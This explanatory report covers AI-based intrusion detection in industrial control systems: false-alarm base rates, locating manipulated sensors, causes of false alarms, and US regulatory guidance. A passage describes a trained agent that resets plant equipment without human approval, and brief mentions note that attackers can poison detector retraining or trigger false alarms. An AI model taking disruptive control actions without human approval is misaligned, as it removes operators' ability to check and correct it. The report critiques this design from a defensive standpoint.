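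Attacks designed to damage a particular process have been difficult partly because the attacker must understand the plant. AI could reduce that work by reading manuals and diagrams. GPT-4o has already done something similar for defenders, mapping SWaT's sensors for ISTGPT. But neither the Monterrey intrusion nor the Siemens campaign shows AI designing such a physical attack, and Dragos and the US agencies give no figures showing that novel attacks have become more frequent.

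The security industry disagrees about what operators should do first. In Infosecurity Magazine, Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, argues that closing off attackers' routes to critical systems matters more than better AI detection. The intrusion at the smaller Polish plant supports his view, since changing the gateway controller's password would have blocked the route the intruders used. But the plant's staff did not know the route was open, and a detector inside the network might have alerted them eight days before the turbine stopped.

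## False alarms in the control room

A detector could probably have raised an alarm at the smaller Polish heat plant eight days before the shutdown, but operators would have had to believe it. Operators have little reason to believe an alarm if nearly all the earlier ones were false. Where attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector is good.

### One attack in a year of readings

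Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 1999. He argued that a detector's usefulness is limited mainly by its false alarms, because normal activity outnumbers attacks so heavily. Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are real:

precision = a·R / (a·R + (1 − a)·F)

where a is the share of samples that belong to attacks, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate.

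Suppose a detector makes one decision a second for a year, and one hour-long attack occurs in that time. The attack accounts for 3,600 of the 31,536,000 samples. If the detector catches 90 percent of those, it correctly flags 3,240 samples. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it also flags about 31,500 normal samples, so its precision is about 9 percent.

| False-positive rate | False flags in the year | Precision |
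|---|---|---|
| 1% | 315,324 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 31,532 | 9.3% |
| 0.01% | 3,153 | 51% |
| 0.001% | 315 | 91% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, catching every attack sample would raise precision only from 9.3 to 10.2 percent. For half of the flags to be real attacks, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.01 percent, which is difficult even to measure. SWaT's four-day test file has about 395,000 normal rows, recorded one per second, so 0.01 percent is about 40 seconds of data, and a single disturbance could cause that many false positives. The calculation also assumes that the threshold keeps working after installation. Some thresholds have failed on SWaT, causing neural detectors to flag about 80 percent of its normal samples.

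Software can merge consecutive flags into one event, so operators need not deal with each flag separately. If runs of false flags last a minute on average, they form about 525 events a year, or ten a week, which cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of 60. The attack's 3,240 flags also merge, ideally into a single event. Only one event in 526 is then real, a precision of 0.2 percent. The precision for individual flags was higher, at 9 percent, only because one long attack produced thousands of them.

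A detector can also wait for several flags in a row before raising an alarm. Three false flags in a row would occur about once in 30 years if false flags were independent, but they tend to come together because a pump that starts slowly can disturb the readings for many seconds. Waiting also delays every real alarm and makes the detector miss any attack shorter than the wait.

### What practitioners do with alarms

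For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who work on protecting control systems. The participants' tasks included raising alarms when something abnormal happens, coordinating the operators' response, and analysing data afterwards to improve the alarm rules. AI-based detectors are not in common use, and the interviews suggested that limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology are barriers to adoption. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) also listed technical capability and regulatory requirements as barriers in an earlier summary of the interviews.

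The practitioners often struggled with the steps after detection, especially finding the cause of an alarm. Fung and colleagues therefore propose building AI tools for diagnosis and running pilot projects in which staff can see how a model works before they rely on it. Better diagnosis would also reduce the time spent on false alarms. Ten false alarms a week take five hours if an operator needs half an hour to dismiss each one, but only 20 minutes if the alarm shows where to look and the operator needs two minutes.

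*How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) reports that three interviewees received an e-mail whenever software detected a possible anomaly, and that false positives led them to ignore these e-mails. The paper covers industrial anomalies in general, not only attacks.

Research on office networks describes in more detail how people judge alarms. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. In a further 21 interviews, analysts attributed most of these to benign triggers, in which the tool detects what it was designed to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation.

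In a plant, the right response to a false alarm depends on its cause. Even a more accurate detector would report an engineer's planned change to a PLC, so the operator needs the maintenance schedule to dismiss that alarm. But if a burst of noise triggered the alarm, the detector's designers need to improve the model.

### Finding the manipulated sensor

An attribution method ranks a plant's signals by how much each contributed to an alarm, so that operators know where to look first. The simplest method ranks them by prediction error. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that the few signals with the largest errors pointed to the correct location in eight of ten SWaT attacks.

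In 2024, Fung, Zeng and Bauer tested this more widely in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, using 67 manipulations of single sensors or actuators from SWaT and WADI and 89 from the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. The table shows how often the manipulated signal ranked first, in the top five or in the top ten when the detector caught the manipulation. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM.

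| Detector | Manipulations detected | First | First five | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Linear forecast | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% |

Even with the convolutional network, an operator who checked only the highest-scoring signal would have gone to the wrong place 61 percent of the time. PASAD and the linear forecast detected more manipulations but located them less accurately. Both model each signal separately, so they also give high scores to healthy equipment that is responding to the attack.

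Timing causes much of the difficulty. The networks used the previous 50 readings as input, and these were still mostly normal if the networks detected an attack at once. If they detected it late, the disturbance had already spread. In one SWaT attack, a forged chemical reading shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The GRU raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after the attack began, when many other signals had already drifted from their expected values.

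Fung and colleagues also tried methods that examine how the network responds to changes in its input. One of them, LEMNA, makes small changes to the input and fits a simpler model to the results. At the moment of detection, LEMNA did worse than the plain error ranking. With the convolutional network, it placed the manipulated signal 25 percent of the way down the list on average. The average position improved to 11 percent when the input window began exactly when the attack did.

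Operators do not know during an attack when it started, but investigators might later estimate the start time from the historian's records. LEMNA also worked about as well on manipulations that the detector had missed, so it could help explain damage that nobody noticed in time. All the methods had trouble with valves and pumps that have only a few fixed states. The most accurate option for live use was a weighted combination of three rankings, calculated 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm.

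Fung and colleagues surveyed seven practitioners to find out how accurate a ranking of suspect signals must be. Three described false positives as a problem, and the phrase "wild goose chases" appears in the survey results. Participants rated hypothetical lists of suspect signals from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The percentages in the table show how often each list would omit the manipulated signal.

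| Signals on the list | High error | Medium error | Low error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | – | – | 2.43 (0%) |

The high error rates roughly match the LSTM's plain error ranking on SWaT, and the medium ones match the best combined ranking. At that accuracy, only the list of 20 signals scored above 3, and it does little to narrow a search among 34. The sample was only seven people, but their ratings suggest attribution must become considerably more accurate before operators find a short list useful.

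### Why a healthy plant raises alarms

Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, discuss the difficulties of running these detectors in city-scale plants, such as one that treats 100 million gallons (about 380 million litres) of water a day. But their measurements come from SWaT, which treats five gallons a minute, about 1/14,000 as much. Their results help explain what causes false alarms, but don't show how many a city should expect.

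One cause of false alarms is a change in how staff run the plant. Operators can switch equipment to manual and change its working range because of demand, maintenance or a shortage of supplies. In SWaT's 2015 data, the water level in the fourth-stage tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. During an exercise in 2020, it was allowed to vary between 250 and 1,000 mm. AICrit had learned the narrower range, so it raised alarms when nothing was wrong.

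Equipment wear also causes false alarms. In 2015, the inlet valve of SWaT's first tank took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close. By 2020 it took 12 to 15 seconds, which also triggered false alarms in AICrit. A rule that allowed ten seconds between the command and the change in flow would have raised no alarms about this valve in 2015, but would have raised one every time the valve moved in 2020.

Recalibration can have a similar effect. Suppose one of two flow meters on the same pipe has always read 0.2 litres a minute too high, and a detector has learned this difference. When a technician corrects the meter, the readings become more accurate but no longer fit the model. The residual remains until someone retrains the detector.

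Lost packets and brief glitches also cause false alarms. Raman and colleagues reduced these by discarding invalid records before they reached the detector and raising an alarm only if a discrepancy lasted longer than a set time. Discarding records has a risk, because attackers can also cause data loss. In 2021, one red team did so by taking down SWaT's historian.

In one comparison of detectors, an operator who chose the one with the fewest false alarms would have picked the one least able to detect a new attack. That detector, a supervised neural network, raised no false alarms and caught more than 99.93 percent of known attacks, but it could not detect novel ones. For the four methods that did not learn from attack examples, the share of alarms that were false ranged from 35 percent (nearest neighbours) to 64 percent (PCA).

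Raman and colleagues recommend retraining detectors regularly, and automatically when new data differ noticeably from old. This would help with the tank and the valve, but retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the data. Staff could instead silence some alarms during planned maintenance, but an intruder could exploit this too. At the smaller Polish plant, staff at first blamed contractors for the attack.

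Network detectors can also raise false alarms when harmless conditions change, such as when a wireless link suffers interference. Lenz and colleagues measured packet timing on three links in a simulated control system but did not count the resulting alarms. Their measurements allow a rough estimate of the alarms from a detector that learns its limits on a wired network and flags any gap between packets more than three standard deviations from the average. The estimate, in the last column of the table, assumes the gaps follow a normal distribution.

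| Link and channel | Standard deviation of the gap | Packets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First link, wired | 0.37 ms | 0.3% |
| First link, good wireless | 0.37 ms | 0.3% |
| First link, disturbed wireless | 1.47 ms | 45% |
| Third link, wired | 0.02 ms | 0.3% |
| Third link, good wireless | 0.12 ms | 62% |
| Third link, disturbed wireless | 0.67 ms | 93% |

The third link carries ten packets a second, so this detector would raise about six flags a second on it even with a perfect wireless channel. The link that was most regular on the wire gets the most flags because the detector learned the tightest limits there. Wider limits would remove these flags but also hide small timing changes made by an attacker.

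### A missed attack, an ignored alarm and a needless shutdown

If operators ignore a correct alarm, the attack does as much damage as if the detector had missed it, although a benchmark would count the attack as detected. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. A malware detector that Target had recently installed for $1.6 million raised an alarm. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

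The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this normal. False positives have made most security teams reluctant to let software take any action that could interrupt business.

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and on what the action costs. Suppose a shutdown costs c and prevents a loss L if the attack is real. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, shutting down pays on average only if

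p > c / L

If one alarm in 526 is a real attack, shutting down at every alarm is worthwhile only if an attack would cost more than 526 times as much as a shutdown. That could be true of an explosion or contaminated drinking water, but not of a tank that overflows into a drain.

A simple check can change this calculation. Suppose an operator first reads a gauge that the attacker cannot reach, and this confirms every real attack and rules out 99 percent of the false alarms. About five false alarms a year then remain alongside the one real alarm, so p rises to 16 percent. A shutdown is worthwhile if the attack would cost a little over six times as much as the shutdown.

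Automatic action can make sense when false alarms are very rare and the action causes little disruption. The security software at the large Polish heat plant met both conditions, since no legitimate program needed to touch its decoy files and blocking one program did not stop the plant.

According to SANS, a security training organisation, delays in real incidents and exercises often occur because people are unsure who has the authority to isolate control systems. SANS sells courses on this subject, but its claim is plausible for a plant where the security team receives the alarm and the operators are responsible for the process.

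### An agent that restarts the process

In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent that acts without human approval. They built a software emulation of a plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts from different parts of the network. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its address and passwords, which shuts the intruder out but can interrupt operation.

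The agent cannot see the intruder, so its best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the attack has progressed and updates them with each new set of counts. A small neural network turns a summary of these guesses into an action. It learned by trial and error to keep the total cost low, using these costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| A corrupted tank process | 10 in every 30-second step |
| A computer the intruder has fully explored | 3.5 in every step |
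| Resetting one computer | 2 |
| Resetting one tank process | 3 |

In 20 trials against each of three kinds of attacker, the agent's costs came close to those of an ideal version that could see everything the attacker did. One kind of attacker adapted by avoiding equipment the agent had recently reset.

These costs make the agent quick to act. Resetting a tank process has the same cost as nine seconds of corruption, and resetting all three computers and both processes has a cost of 12, equal to 36 seconds of corruption. If a real plant lost an hour of production with each restart, these values would lead to far too many resets. Le and Stadler also assume that a reset takes effect immediately, and they have not yet considered operational safety.

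Base rates are also a problem. Every run lasted 50 minutes and included an attacker, so the agent was never tested over a long period without an attack. A year contains about 1.05 million 30-second steps. If the agent needlessly reset something in 0.1 percent of them, it would interrupt the plant almost three times a day. The published figures combine the attacker's damage with the losses from resets, so they do not show how many resets were needless.

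Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent also relies on a model of the attacker's behavior to update its estimates. Its good results are therefore weak evidence about novel attacks. Le and Stadler did not study how well the method transfers to other attacks or other plants.

Automatic resets would also let an intruder stop a plant by causing false alarms, without operating a valve. In Jia and colleagues' study, the attacker could make a detector flag most of SWaT's normal readings.

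Pogorelec suggests using only the first half of the system, a display that shows operators the probability that an intruder controls each computer. The operators would still decide whether to reset anything. They would respond more slowly than the agent, but a false estimate would lead to an unnecessary check instead of an outage.

### Official guidance on AI and human control

In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved in the decision. They are concerned that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

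The agencies' advice also applies to detectors. Owners should first ask whether an established tool already meets their needs, which favours trying simple checks before a neural network. They should also know how often the system will be wrong, and how its false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. The agencies warn that alarm errors can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime. They give no maximum number of false alarms, so each plant has to set its own.

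So that AI systems fail safely, CISA and ASD's ACSC ask for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and for performance limits that trigger this return. Staff need to keep practising manual operation and should learn to check AI output against other sources, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. A passive detector easily meets part of this requirement because the plant keeps running if the detector fails. Le and Stadler's agent would need more safeguards, at least a person to approve each process reset and a rule for when to switch the agent off.

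The agencies also recommend sending data out of the control network instead of giving the AI system permanent access to that network. They encourage tools that explain a model's decisions. They say it is unclear whether current tools are good enough for OT, and the attribution results support that caution.

The North American power grid has binding rules on network monitoring. *CIP-015-1*, issued by NERC, which sets the grid's reliability standards, requires utilities to collect data on traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity in it, and evaluate what they detect to decide on further action. The rules apply to the most important control systems, and to those of medium importance that outside networks can reach.

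NERC does not prescribe a detection method, mention AI or set a limit on false alarms. A utility could comply by using either a list of permitted connections or a neural network. The evaluation step implies that detection alone does not justify action, but NERC does not require a person to do the evaluation. Texas RE, which oversees these standards in Texas, advises utilities in *Internal Network Security Monitoring* to consider how they define "anomalous", keep tuning their systems and plan how they will evaluate alarms.

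Data-retention rules require utilities to keep monitoring data connected with activity they have judged anomalous, at least until they have dealt with it. They need not keep data unrelated to any detected anomaly, so if a detector misses a novel attack, the traffic that would reveal it may be gone by the time anyone looks.

The US energy regulator, FERC, approved a second version of the standard on 10 August 2026. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2025) describes its extension to supporting systems, such as those that control electronic and physical access. These systems are worth monitoring because the Polish attackers gained administrator rights on the firewalls at wind and solar farms. According to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* (2026), the extension applies to control centres from 1 October 2029, a year after the first version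 takes effect, and to the last sites from 1 October 2031.
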